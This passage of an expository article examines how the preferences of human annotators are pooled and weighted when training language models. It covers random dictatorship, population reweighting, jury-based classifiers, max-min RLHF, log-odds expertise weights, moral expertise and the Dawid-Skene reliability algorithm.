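where μ_z is the share of labels that favour the first response. A simple lottery has exactly the same impact. For each question, it draws a teacher at random, in proportion to who labelled that question, and follows that teacher's choice. If teachers also label almost without randomness, and each one supplies the same share of labels on every question, the lottery amounts to picking one teacher and using that person's ideal model throughout. Economists call this a *random dictatorship*. With the unequal workloads above, each of the 55 would have a 1.3% chance of being the dictator, and each of the 45 a 0.65% chance.

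The result depends on four assumptions. People's values must be weighted sums of fixed features, but training often changes the features too. Training and use must involve the same mix of questions. Teachers must be nearly deterministic, though the error from their remaining randomness shrinks exponentially as they become more decisive. Finally, the model must act on its fitted probabilities. Strong optimisation exaggerates these probabilities, which Wojtowicz and colleagues show benefits people whose preferences tend to agree with the model's and harms people whose preferences tend to oppose them. In the example with a 71% share, a student trained with β at 0.1 gives A about 89% of the time, so proportional influence during fitting doesn't guarantee proportional behaviour afterwards.

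The assumption that each teacher's share is the same for every question probably fails when teachers write their own prompts. Kirk and colleagues sorted 70% of their participants' opening prompts into 22 topics and found some statistically significant links between people's backgrounds and the topics they raised, though every topic attracted a varied group. When shares differ between questions, the weights do too. A teacher who labels many questions about elderly care and few about religion has more influence over the student's advice on care homes than over its advice on prayer.

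Wojtowicz and colleagues also calculate what happens when a developer gives slightly more weight to one teacher on one question. To a first approximation, total welfare changes by the difference between the teacher's probability of choosing a response and the model's, multiplied by how much people's welfare changes when the model's answer to that question shifts. Extra weight for a teacher who already agrees with the model therefore has no effect. Pooled training makes these effects cancel on average over the data, but the best set of weights would make each of them zero. A developer who could identify the non-zero effects could therefore raise total welfare by changing only the weights.

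The same proof shows that ordinary training can reach any weighted average of the teachers' preferences if the developer can choose a separate weight for each teacher on each question. With equal weights, training can reach at most one model that fits the teachers' combined choices exactly, whichever questions the developer asks. The developer's control over whose values the student acquires therefore comes mostly from choosing the weights.

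### Who the teachers have been

Early pools were small and made up of people who were easy to recruit. The best known is the group of about 40 contractors OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Kirk and colleagues describe other early samples as small or biased, with recruits from narrow crowdwork or technology communities. Gordon and colleagues calculated that, on average, 74% of the people who rated each comment in the toxicity data were White. A classifier trained on the majority's ratings reflects that make-up, but the model contains no record of it.

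PRISM was an attempt to build a more representative pool. In late 2023, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the responses. Each rating links to an anonymised profile of the participant's background and stated values. In Britain and the United States, the team recruited participants to match the census by age, gender and ethnicity. For other countries, they ran 33 separate studies, with quotas to stop the places with the most online workers from dominating. The participants were still disproportionately White, Western and educated, and all spoke English.

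*PRISM-X* (2026), a later study that uses the data for experiments on personalised models, reports 300 participants in each of the British and American samples. Together they make up 40% of the participants, while the two countries have about 5% of the world's population. This is the largest hidden weight in a dataset designed for worldwide participation. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge the bias towards two countries that AI research already over-represents. They accepted it because the recruitment platform offered representative samples only in those two countries, and guaranteed representativeness only for samples of at least 300.

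*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a larger survey led by researchers at Meta, compared the public with the models themselves. It covered 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and picked one of four responses to each. The researchers prepared three of the responses, two expressing opposite values and one balanced, and the fourth was the ordinary output of a Llama model. Most of the prompts tested two dimensions that political scientists use to summarise the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from emphasising economic and physical security ("survival") to emphasising personal autonomy ("self-expression").

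In every country, people's choices were spread widely over both dimensions and centred near the balanced response. When 21 leading models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their scores fell in the secular and self-expressive corner. Only 41% of people scored within the models' range. The rest were more traditional or more concerned with security than every model. The bias was smaller in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and security-minded answers.

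The 41% figure is imprecise because another language model classified the responses, and it was right between 80% and 91% of the time on examples with known labels. The main analysis also excludes cases where people chose the Llama response, which may make the public look more different from the models than it is. The study shows that the models' values match the public's poorly, but not that unrepresentative teachers caused the gap. The text used in the first stage of training and the developers' instructions could also have caused it.

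It also identifies a limit on what a better pool can achieve, since teachers can choose only among responses that a model has produced. In 60–80% of cases, four responses sampled from a model in the usual way included no traditional response, or no security-minded one. If the student never drafts an answer that treats looking after a parent at home as a family duty, teachers who hold that view can't vote for it, however many there are and however much weight each one has.

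Zhang and colleagues tested this by training models on PRISM's prompts. Four common methods, including DPO, performed poorly at teaching any of the four values from responses written by 21 different models. All four methods did much better when a single model wrote the responses after being told to make them "represent diverse values". On the survey prompts, that instruction raised the share of response sets with at least one traditional response from 15% to 60%, and with at least one security-minded response from 30% to 53%. The team then used the technique to collect Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries, with annotators balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 response sets, so developers can see how people disagree about the same responses.

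### Reweighting to match a population

A developer who already has an unrepresentative pool can correct for it with a standard method from opinion polling. Each teacher's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. Suppose 10 of the 100 care-home teachers are over 60, but people over 60 make up 30% of the users the student will serve. Each older teacher gets a weight of 30/10 = 3, and each younger one gets 70/90, or about 0.78.

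The correction makes the result less precise because it now leans heavily on a few people. If teachers' judgements are independent and equally variable, a weighted average is as precise as an unweighted average over

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

teachers. Survey statisticians call this the effective sample size. For the weights above it is 10,000/144.4, or about 69, so the developer has in effect lost 31 of the 100 teachers and the margin of error grows by a fifth. If only two of the teachers were over 60, each would need a weight of 15 and the effective sample size would fall to 20. A careless click by one of those two would count 21 times as much as the same mistake by a younger teacher. Pollsters often cap large weights for this reason and accept some remaining bias.

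By the same arithmetic, cutting the British and American participants' share of the total weight in PRISM from 40% to 5% would reduce the effective sample from 1,500 to just under 1,000, before any correction for imbalances among the other countries.

Reweighting also assumes that the members of a group who are in the pool resemble those who aren't. Older people who judge chatbot responses online are probably more comfortable with technology than most people their age, and tripling their weight triples the influence of that difference. Reweighting also can't help a group with no members in the pool, such as French speakers who don't know English, whom PRISM didn't include.

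Hiring more teachers improves precision but doesn't remove a bias they share. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, study labels that depend partly on whom an item is about. They derive an upper limit on how differently a majority vote can treat two groups, and this limit grows with the square root of the number of annotators if all of them lean the same way. They conclude that majority voting in small crowds can accumulate bias instead of filtering it out.

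Suppose each teacher independently marks 55% of borderline comments by one group of users as toxic and 45% of equally borderline comments by another, a gap of ten percentage points. The majority verdict of 25 such teachers has a gap of about 39 points, and with 101 teachers it reaches 69. As more teachers vote, the random variation in their votes averages out, so the slight lean they share usually decides the verdict. Training the reward model on vote shares instead of majority labels would keep its gap at ten points. Singer and colleagues prove that when items do have correct labels and enough annotators are reliable, the majority's gap approaches the gap in the correct labels as the number of annotators grows.

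### Assigning seats to groups

A developer can also choose a pool that doesn't match the population. For a question about harassment, they might want to hear more from the people who are usually its targets, even if those people are a small part of the public. Gordon and colleagues built a system, modeled on a jury, for making such choices openly. The developer fills 12 seats by describing who should sit in each, for example six women and six men, or four conservatives, four liberals and four independents.

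The system predicts how the people in those seats would vote on each new comment instead of asking them. It combines a language model, which represents the comment's text, with the kind of software that recommends films, which learns individual tastes from past ratings. It predicts how every annotator in the dataset would rate the comment on a scale from 0 to 4, then draws 100 juries that fit the description and averages the ratings within each. The verdict is the median of those 100 averages.

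Modelling individuals reduced error more than modelling groups did. A standard classifier predicted a person's rating with an average error of 0.90 points. Adding group membership reduced the error to 0.81, and adding the individual's own record reduced it to 0.61. Demographic categories therefore captured only part of the disagreement, which is a reason for caution about reweighting by demographic group. The jury system's accuracy also differed less between groups. Its average error was 0.65 points for Black annotators and 0.62 for Asian annotators, compared with 1.12 and 0.83 for the standard classifier.

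To find out what weights people would choose, the researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design a jury, and 16 gave usable answers. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original data and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points between moderators. The reversals were concentrated among divisive comments. Two randomly chosen annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time about comments whose verdict changed, and 37.2% about the rest.

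Some of those reversals probably came from better prediction rather than the new juries. Even for groups of annotators drawn from the original data, the jury system predicted the average rating more accurately than the standard classifier, with an error of 0.27 against 0.41. The experiment also used a classifier that scores comments, and a student that writes its own answers might respond differently to a change of weights. Still, the results give a rough idea of how much a jury's composition can matter on a contested task, even among moderators who mostly aimed for diverse juries.

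The system can also search for the smallest change of seats that would reverse a verdict. In the care-home case with the Borda rule, a jury with seven seats for the first group and five for the second chooses B. With eight seats for the first group, the result is a tie, and with nine, the jury chooses A. A family that received B could learn that the advice depended on two of the 12 seats, which they could not learn from a set of trained parameters.

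Jury seats can also vary with the subject. Gordon and colleagues suggest adding women to a jury that considers misogynistic comments. Teachers' weights also differ by question in ordinary pooled training, but here someone sets them deliberately. That person has to decide which subjects call for which jurors, and a developer could just as easily use the system to exclude a group. Gordon and colleagues recommend that organisations publish the composition of their juries so that others can challenge it.

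### Protecting the group that does worst

Instead of choosing weights directly, a developer can choose a goal and let the goal determine them. *MaxMin-RLHF*, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, treats teachers as belonging to hidden types with different preferences and trains the student for whichever type fares worst. In symbols, the student solves

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[u_g(y)\big],$$

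where u_g(y) is the value of response y to group g.

Suppose the 55 care-home teachers value A at 1, B at 0.6 and C at 0, while the other 45 value A at 0, B at 1 and C at 0.6. Weighted by group size, the averages are 0.55 for A, 0.78 for B and 0.27 for C. A student trained to maximise the average always gives B, so the larger group gets 0.6 and the smaller group gets 1.

The max-min student maximizes the lower of the two groups' scores, which is 0.6 if it always gives B. It never gives C, because both groups prefer B to C. If it gives A with probability a and B otherwise, the first group gets 0.6 + 0.4a and the second gets 1 − a. The lower score is highest when the two are equal, which happens when a is 0.4/1.4, or 0.286. The student therefore gives B 71% of the time and A 29% of the time, and each group gets 0.714. The average over all 100 teachers falls from 0.78 to 0.714.

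This solution also implies a weight for each group. A student that maximises a weighted sum will mix A and B only if their weighted sums are equal. With weight w on the first group, that means w = 0.6w + (1 − w), so w is 1/1.4, and the larger group's weight rises from 0.55 to 0.714. Max-min training protects whichever group is worst off, which here is the majority, although people often describe it as a protection for minorities. Group size doesn't enter the calculation, so the student would give the same mixture if the first group had 99 members and the second had one.

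Because a group's size doesn't affect its weight, how the groups are defined matters a lot. A developer who splits off a few teachers with unusual tastes into their own group gives them as much protection as everyone else combined. Small groups also have the least data, so the group that seems worst off may just have the noisiest estimate.

The method also needs to compare how satisfied different groups are, which comparisons between responses can't show. Only the gaps between Bradley-Terry scores affect a group's choices, so adding 0.3 to every value for the second group leaves its choices unchanged. But it raises the probability of A from 29% to 50%, because that group now looks better off. Doubling the second group's original values instead raises the probability to 58%. Developers have to set a starting point and a scale for each group before they can tell which is doing worst, and those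 decisions also affect how much each group counts.

Wojtowicz and colleagues measure each person's benefit from the same starting point, a model that chooses at random. They then maximise total welfare while guaranteeing that nobody falls below a chosen floor. This is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum in which only people constrained by the floor can receive extra weight. Setting the floor as high as possible for everyone gives the max-min solution. In the care-home example, the first group's weight rises from 0.55 to 1.125 while the second's stays at 0.45, so the first group again has 71% of the total. A lower floor needs less intervention. For instance, a floor of zero guarantees only that nobody does worse than under random choice.

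The simulations of these policies used preferences estimated for 2,387 annotators from Community Alignment. Ordinary RLHF, maximising total welfare and the equal-weight random dictatorship all left some people worse off than random choice would have. A floor prevented losses beyond the chosen level but reduced average welfare, and higher floors reduced it more. Most of that reduction came from a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with nearly everyone else's. The estimates compress each response to 15 features, so they may miss much of what people cared about. But the result shows that strong guarantees for individuals can let a few unusual people determine a large part of the outcome.

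Suppose that society's preferences over uncertain outcomes and each person's preferences obey the standard axioms of expected utility, and that society is indifferent whenever everyone is. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that society must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Max-min breaks one of those axioms because it ranks the mixture of A and B above either response alone, whereas someone who maximises expected utility never strictly prefers a gamble to all of its possible prizes. Defenders of max-min can reply that a fair gamble has value in itself, because it gives both groups a chance.

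Developers who accept Harsanyi's axioms still have to find the weights, because the theorem doesn't specify them. In the care-home example, B is the best response if the first group's weight is below 0.714, and A is best if it is above. Requiring equal weights isn't enough, because doubling one person's utility scale has the same effect as doubling their weight. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, expect that the right weights for different groups may change between stages of development, and argue that people should decide them democratically.

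## Weighting teachers by expertise

A common proposal is to give more weight to teachers who know more. If a user asks about a drug, most people would want a pharmacist's judgement to count for more than a stranger's. When a question has a correct answer, and the developer knows how often each teacher gets such questions right, the developer can find the best weights with a short calculation. For example, if two responses recommend different doses of a medicine and only one dose is safe, a teacher's *accuracy* is the probability that the teacher picks the response with the safe dose.

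The oldest result on this subject, the French mathematician Condorcet's *jury theorem* of 1785, concerns equal votes. It assumes that all voters have the same accuracy p and that their judgements are independent, meaning that knowing whether one voter is right doesn't help predict whether another is. If p is above one half, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the number of voters grows (taking odd numbers to avoid ties). For example, if p is 0.6, a single teacher is right 60% of the time, the majority vote of five teachers 68%, and that of 101 teachers about 98%. If p is below one half, the majority's accuracy falls toward zero as voters are added.

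Independence is hard to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that a secret ballot doesn't guarantee it, because people who never speak to each other can still be misled by the same evidence. Suppose each teacher is right 70% of the time on the 80% of comparisons that are straightforward, but only 30% of the time on the other 20%, which pair a correct response with a wrong but well-written one. Each teacher's average accuracy is 62%, so the majority vote of a large pool would almost always be right if the teachers' errors were independent. Here, the majority's accuracy levels off at 80%, because adding teachers makes the majority more likely to choose the well-written mistakes.

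### The log-odds rule

Now let the teachers differ in accuracy, with teacher i right with probability p_i. Let F be the teachers who chose the first response and S those who chose the second. If the first response is correct, everyone in F is right and everyone in S is wrong. With independent judgements, the probability of that pattern of votes is the product of p_i over F and 1 − p_i over S. If the second response is correct, the two groups change places. Dividing one probability by the other gives

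$$\frac{P(\text{votes} \mid \text{first correct})}{P(\text{votes} \mid \text{second correct})} = \frac{\prod_{i\in F} p_i/(1-p_i)}{\prod_{i\in S} p_i/(1-p_i)}.$$

If the two responses were equally likely to be correct beforehand, the best choice is the first whenever this ratio is above 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the developer should add up

$$w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

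on each side and pick the side with the larger total. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, proved that no other rule is right more often. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, also cite a 1979 proof by Shapley.

| Accuracy | Weight | Teachers at 60% needed to outvote this one, if they all agree |
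|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 2 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 3 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 6 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 12 |

If one teacher is right 90% of the time and four others are each right 60% of the time, an equal vote is right 78.6% of the time, well below the best teacher alone. The log-odds rule gives the best teacher a weight of 2.20 and the other four a combined weight of 1.62, so the four can never change the result, even when they all agree. The weighted vote is therefore right 90% of the time, no better than the best teacher alone. Adding two more teachers at 60% would let the six overrule the best one when they are unanimous, but accuracy would rise only to 90.1%.

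Less accurate teachers help more when the best ones can disagree with each other. Shapley and Grofman consider a group in which two people are each right 90% of the time and three are each right 60% of the time. An equal vote is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than following one of the best members (90%), but the weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. Under the weighted vote, the two best members decide when they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when they don't.

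A teacher's weight depends only on that teacher's own accuracy, so a developer can calculate it once and keep it when other teachers join or leave the pool. A teacher who guesses at random gets a weight of zero. One who is right 40% of the time gets −0.41, because a vote from someone who is usually wrong is evidence for the other response.

The rule also gives the probability that the winning response is correct, which a majority label would not record. This probability is the logistic function σ applied to the difference between the two totals. It is only 64% when the teacher at 90% disagrees with all four of the others.

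Overestimating an expert can erase the benefit of weighting. If the supposed 90% teacher is right only 70% of the time, following that teacher gives 70% accuracy, while an equal vote would have given 71.7%. At a true accuracy of 60%, the figures are 60% and 68.3%. The developer therefore needs a good estimate of accuracy, which is hard to get when there are no known answers to test teachers against.

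Shared mistakes cause a larger problem, since the derivation multiplied the probabilities as if the teachers were independent. Ten experts with the same training, each 80% accurate, have a combined weight of 13.9, and it would take 35 independent teachers who are each 60% accurate to outvote them. But if the ten always give the same answer, they provide only as much evidence as one expert, and four of the 60% teachers should be enough. Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping people who tend to err together into blocs, estimating the accuracy of each bloc's verdict, and giving the log-odds weights to the blocs.

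### When no answer is correct

The care-home question may have no correct answer against which to measure a teacher's accuracy. Nitzan and Paroush say their rule is for people "with identical objectives" but different abilities to achieve them. The 55 teachers who want a recommendation and the 45 who want the assistant to hold back have different objectives.

A developer can still use the formula after defining what counts as correct. Shapley and Grofman propose the choice that a majority would make in an infinitely large population, so accuracy means agreement with that majority. Suppose the public divides as the teachers do, and that over many similar questions the 55 teachers who chose A agree with the public majority 90% of the time, while the 45 who chose B agree with it only 10% of the time. Each teacher in the first group gets a weight of 2.20, and each in the second gets −2.20. Each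 of the 45 votes for B now counts as a vote for A, so the result is effectively unanimous. This is a sensible way to find out what most people want, but it gives the minority even less say than ignoring their votes would.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes another approach, in which each voter judges what is best for themselves. Majority voting can then find the option that is best for most people, even though nobody is trying to find it. Voters are accurate in this case if they know their own interests, and a doctor has no obvious advantage over a retired bus driver in judging what is best for the bus driver. Professional credentials would therefore be a poor basis for weights. This approach also doesn't quite fit the care-home case, where the teachers are judging advice for somebody else's family.

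A third possibility is that moral questions have correct answers and some people are better at finding them. According to the encyclopedia, jury theorems need only a fact that exists before the vote and doesn't depend on it, so they are compatible with several theories of what moral facts are. The log-odds rule would then apply to moral questions as it does to medicine, provided someone could measure each teacher's accuracy.

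### Rationality parameters

In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) represent each teacher's expertise with a separate value of η, which they call the teacher's *rationality parameter*. As in the discussion of distortion, η measures how sharply choices follow values. All teachers share the same values u, so teacher i prefers y to z with probability σ(η_i[u(y) − u(z)]). At η = 0 a teacher picks at random, and as η grows the teacher makes fewer mistakes.

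Weighting teachers by their rationality parameters η_i is closely related to the log-odds rule. If y is better than z by an amount Δ, teacher i's accuracy on that pair is σ(η_iΔ), and its log-odds are η_iΔ. The ratio of two teachers' log-odds weights on the same pair therefore always equals the ratio of their rationality parameters. For accuracies of 90% and 60%, this ratio is about 5.4 to 1.

In training, η_i multiplies the score difference inside the Bradley-Terry loss. When two responses have equal scores, a comparison pulls on the gap between them with a force of η_i/2, so doubling η_i doubles the pull. Unlike the fixed weight w_i in the general weighted loss, however, a high η_i makes a teacher's surprising choices count for much more and predictable ones for less. Suppose the reward model scores y two points above z. If a teacher with η = 1 chooses z, the choice pulls the gap back with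 a force of 0.88. The same choice from a teacher with η = 3 pulls with a force of 2.99, slightly more than three times as hard. If they choose y instead, the first teacher's choice pulls with a force of 0.12 and the second's with less than 0.01, because the model already gives the second teacher a near-certain probability of choosing y.

A single parameter also applies to every subject, so a pharmacist with five times another teacher's η on questions about drugs would also have five times the η on poems. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) suggests letting the parameter vary between situations to capture specialisation, but keeps it constant in its analysis.

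Freedman and colleagues restrict their method to teachers who share values, and treat combining different values as a separate, open problem. If a developer fits the formula to the care-home teachers anyway, the split between A and B can only be modeled as mistakes by one side or the other.

### Choosing which teacher to ask

Expert judgements cost more, so a developer may prefer to choose whom to ask instead of collecting everyone's comparisons and weighting them afterwards. Not asking a teacher is equivalent to giving them a weight of zero for that comparison. Freedman and colleagues study this decision as a repeated choice between acting on what the system has learned and paying a teacher for another comparison. Their method, *active teacher selection*, continually estimates each item's value and plans several steps ahead by simulating what might follow from each choice.

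Their main experiment simulates software that recommends research papers to a student. It can recommend a conference, from which the student then reads a paper, or ask one of three professors which of two kinds of paper is more relevant. The professors have rationality parameters of 0, 0.01 and 50. Over 20 versions of the problem, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps each, active teacher selection gained the most value for the student and learned the most accurate relevance scores. When the method could decide only when to ask, and the professor was drawn at random, it usually failed to identify the best conference.

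Active selection's advantage over ordinary practice is less clear, because part of it may come from the weakness of the second professor. The simpler methods collected comparisons for a fixed period and then estimated the relevance scores from that professor's answers. If relevance scores run from 1 to 8, as in the paper's illustration, the second professor picks the best kind of paper over the worst only 51.7% of the time. With longer collection periods, the simpler methods still chose the best conference about as often as active selection did, though they lost more value while learning.

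In a second simulation, the "teachers" were three ways of detecting COVID-19 in a vaccine trial: a symptom survey costing $1.20, an antigen test at $42 and a laboratory RT-PCR test at $62. From published data, Freedman and colleagues estimated rationality parameters of 0.36, 1.32 and 2.54, which correspond to accuracies of 59%, 79% and 93% for a value gap of one. Active selection identified the best vaccine with few tests. Vaccinating people at random without testing anyone earned slightly more on average, because it avoided the cost of testing, but it did not identify the best vaccine.

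These problems are tiny compared with training a language model. Each has only three kinds of item, and the software can track every combination of values it considers possible, which nobody could do for a reward model with billions of parameters. Freedman and colleagues also warn that estimates of rationality might correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, so a system would ask some groups less often and lose their perspectives.

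Because very decisive choices hide how large a difference is, the most rational teacher isn't always the best one to ask. For a teacher with a known η, the standard statistical measure of how much one choice tells us about the gap Δ is

$$I = \eta^2\,\sigma(\eta\Delta)\big[1-\sigma(\eta\Delta)\big].$$

A teacher provides the most information about the size of the gap Δ when ηΔ is about 2.4, which means the teacher is right about that pair 92% of the time. When the gap is one, a teacher whose η is 2.4 provides almost a hundred times as much of this information as a teacher whose η is 10.

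Barnett and colleagues simulated restaurant recommendations with 21 teachers whose rationality parameters ran from 0 to 4. Choosing the teacher whose answer was calculated to most improve the current estimate worked better than always asking the most rational one. This method favoured highly rational teachers at first, while the software was still learning which features were good or bad. It moved to less rational ones as the remaining uncertainty shifted to how much each feature mattered.

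The method works only because the software has each teacher's η. Without it, a 60–40 split could come from a careless teacher judging a large difference or a careful one judging a small difference. Freedman and colleagues show that a developer can estimate these parameters by giving the teachers the same pair repeatedly, but the developer must know which item is better. Unlike simulated teachers, real people may also remember and repeat their earlier answers.

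### Experts and crowds on the same comparisons

In practice, developers rarely know how accurate each teacher is, so they use credentials instead. This changes the training data more when experts and other people judge the same responses more differently. Freedman and colleagues cite three training projects, from 2020 and 2022, in which annotators and researchers disagreed between 23% and 37% of the time.

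*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares a pool of crowdworkers with a pool of screened experts, using the public dataset MultiPref. Two people from each pool judged each of its 10,461 comparisons between responses from six models. The two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of items. To avoid breaking ties within a pool, Jha's main analysis covers only the 2,885 items on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The pools gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these items. They named opposite winners on 9.2%, and on the other 14.4% one pool called a tie and the other didn't.

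Disagreement among the experts limits how much extra weight they could deserve. When two experts give different verdicts, at most one can be right, so if every item had a correct verdict, the experts' average accuracy could be at most about 75%. The log-odds weight for 75% accuracy is 1.10, half that of the 90% teacher in the earlier example. If the items had no correct verdict, accuracy would be undefined and could not be used to set weights.

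It is harder to say how much of the 9.2% comes from expertise. Two pairs of people from a single pool, each person independently choosing the better response 82% of the time, would unanimously pick opposite winners about as often. Jha doesn't compare two pairs of experts, or two pairs of crowdworkers, which would show how much of the disagreement is chance. Three AI judges agreed more with the crowd than with the experts, which is some sign of a systematic difference. But two groups with some claim to expertise disagreed almost as often as the experts and the crowd did. In a second dataset, the benchmark's own authors and a group of recruited experts named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable items.

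The main result also comes from only 2,885 items, which are 27.6% of the dataset and probably easier than the rest. When Jha used all the items, the share with opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how Jha counted split pairs. Each pool had only two people per item. Jha is an independent researcher working alone, and others have yet to reproduce the findings.

Switching between experts and crowdworkers didn't change the ranking of the six models, because many of the differences cancelled out in the averages. Jha calculates that the same switch would have an 86% chance of changing the ranking of ten models with similar overall results. Jha expects a reward model to reflect more of the difference between the two groups because it learns from individual verdicts, but the study didn't include one.

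### Could moral expertise justify a weight?

In the care-home case, if the developer trains on majority labels, a small difference in weight is enough to change the student's answer. A beats B by 55 votes to 45, but the result reverses if the teachers who prefer B get more than 55/45, or about 1.22, times the weight of the others. B then beats both alternatives, and the student learns to give it. (Training on vote shares already puts B ahead.) With log-odds weights, a teacher who is right 62.1% of the time gets 1.22 times the weight of one who is right 60% of the time. A test of 100 questions measures one teacher's accuracy with a standard error of about five percentage points, so establishing such a difference for an individual would take a lot of testing, even with a perfect answer key.

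A developer might want to give that weight because the 45 include more doctors and social workers, who know what usually happens after a move into care. In the example, though, nobody has a fact wrong. In a real pool, the developer could give all the teachers the relevant facts before they judge, without changing how much anyone's vote counts. The weight would have to rest on *moral expertise*, in the sense that some people are more reliable than others about what is right.

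Philosophers disagree about whether anyone has moral expertise. A post on the blog of Oxford University Press argues that moral philosophers have mastered the relevant information on their subjects, and that their views deserve "at least a degree of deference". It concedes that testing expertise in ethics differs from testing it in chemistry. Sreenivasen (2023) goes further and rejects what he describes as a recent consensus against moral deference. He argues that if someone else knows the right thing for you to do and you don't, you may take their advice, and often should.

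Even modest deference to experts could have large effects. Suppose ten of 100 teachers are ethicists, and nine of the ten think it is wrong to eat factory-farmed meat. Of the other 90 teachers, 30 agree and 60 don't. With equal votes, the view that it is wrong loses 39 to 61. If each ethicist's vote counts four times, that view wins 66 to 64, and a student trained on majority labels would learn a view that only 39 of its 100 teachers hold. Someone who believes the ethicists know better will see this as a correction, like giving the doctor extra weight on a question about doses.

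Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, opposes claims that moral philosophers are moral experts, but rejects four of the usual arguments against them: that moral philosophers disagree too much, that nobody can clearly identify the experts, that morality isn't objective enough for expertise, and that ordinary people don't follow experts' moral advice. His own argument appeals to common-sense morality. An argument of this kind can start from how philosophers test their theories, which is against ordinary moral judgements. A philosopher who rejects a theory because it approves of obvious cruelty is relying on an ability that everyone has. *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts! A Reply To David Archard* disputes Archard's argument. One possible answer is that people who share an ability can still differ in how well they use it, as they do with arithmetic.

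Archard may be right that the difficulty of identifying moral experts doesn't show that there are none. It is still a serious obstacle for a developer, who needs some basis for setting each teacher's weight. In medicine, a patient's recovery or a laboratory result can show who was right. A moral test needs an answer key, and the people who score well will be those who agree with whoever wrote the key. A test of reasoning, such as spotting a bad argument or a consideration that others have missed, avoids this problem. But people on both sides of the care-home question could pass it, so using it to set weights might not favour either response.

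The philosopher David Estlund makes a similar argument about government, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. He accepts that some citizens may be more competent than others, but holds that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so those excluded from power could fairly object. That objection is weaker here because a weight of 1.22 excludes nobody, but the 55 could still ask what evidence justified the weighting that made them lose the vote.

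*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers another explanation of the unease about moral deference. It notes that people defer to experts in many fields but find it suspicious in ethics, and attributes this to the suspicion attached to deferring to a peer, someone in no better position to know than you are. The log-odds rule partly fits this explanation, since it gives equally accurate teachers equal weights and so doesn't support giving one peer a larger vote than the others. But it also gives a reason to listen to peers, because several independent ones who agree can outweigh your own judgement.

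Dowding thinks we should accept advice on moral issues from some bodies, but not because their members know better what is moral. He describes a view on which moral expertise lies in responding thoughtfully to the new problems that technology creates. On that view, a developer could ask ethicists and social workers to list the considerations for and against each response, show this list to all 100 teachers, and then count every teacher's vote equally. The experts would influence the student by persuading other teachers.

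Sreenivasen's defence of deference gives only limited support to weighting teachers by expertise during training. It concerns a person who doesn't know what to do and accepts advice from someone who does. The 55 teachers already have a considered view, and the weight would override it whether or not they accepted the experts' advice. Families who later ask the student model about a care home would also be deferring, but without knowing whose judgement they had accepted.

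## Estimating reliability from agreement between teachers

Without an answer key, developers can estimate the accuracies that the log-odds rule needs from how often teachers agree with each other. Two teachers can agree and both be wrong, but under the right assumptions, agreement rates among three teachers are enough to estimate each teacher's accuracy.

Suppose every comparison has a correct answer and the teachers' errors are independent. Teachers 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if p₁ and p₂ are their accuracies, they agree at the rate a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). This rearranges to

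$$2a_{12}-1=(2p_1-1)(2p_2-1).$$

A third teacher adds two more equations of the same kind, and solving all three gives

$$(2p_1-1)^2=\frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}.$$

If teachers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of comparisons, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the right-hand side is 0.64. Then 2p₁ − 1 is either 0.8 or −0.8. The positive root gives the three teachers accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, and the negative root gives 10%, 20% and 30%. Both solutions fit the data, because three teachers who are usually wrong agree as often as three who are usually right. To choose between them, the developer has to assume that the pool is right more often than wrong.

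### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

In larger pools, teachers judge different items, and some favour particular answers. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method for this situation in 1979. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to comparisons in which a teacher can prefer either response or call a tie.

The algorithm describes each teacher with a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the teacher gives each answer when each answer is the true one. A teacher who avoids taking sides, for example, will have high numbers in the column for ties. The true answers and the matrices are both unknown, so the algorithm estimates each from the other:

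1. Guess the true answers. The usual first guess is the vote share, so if five of seven teachers prefer the first response, it is the true winner with probability 5/7.
2. Estimate each teacher's error rates against that guess. If γ_it is the current probability that the true answer to item i is t, and y_ij is teacher j's answer, then the chance that teacher j answers k when the truth is t is

$$C^{(j)}_{tk}=\frac{\sum_i \gamma_{it}\,\mathbb{1}[y_{ij}=k]}{\sum_i \gamma_{it}},$$

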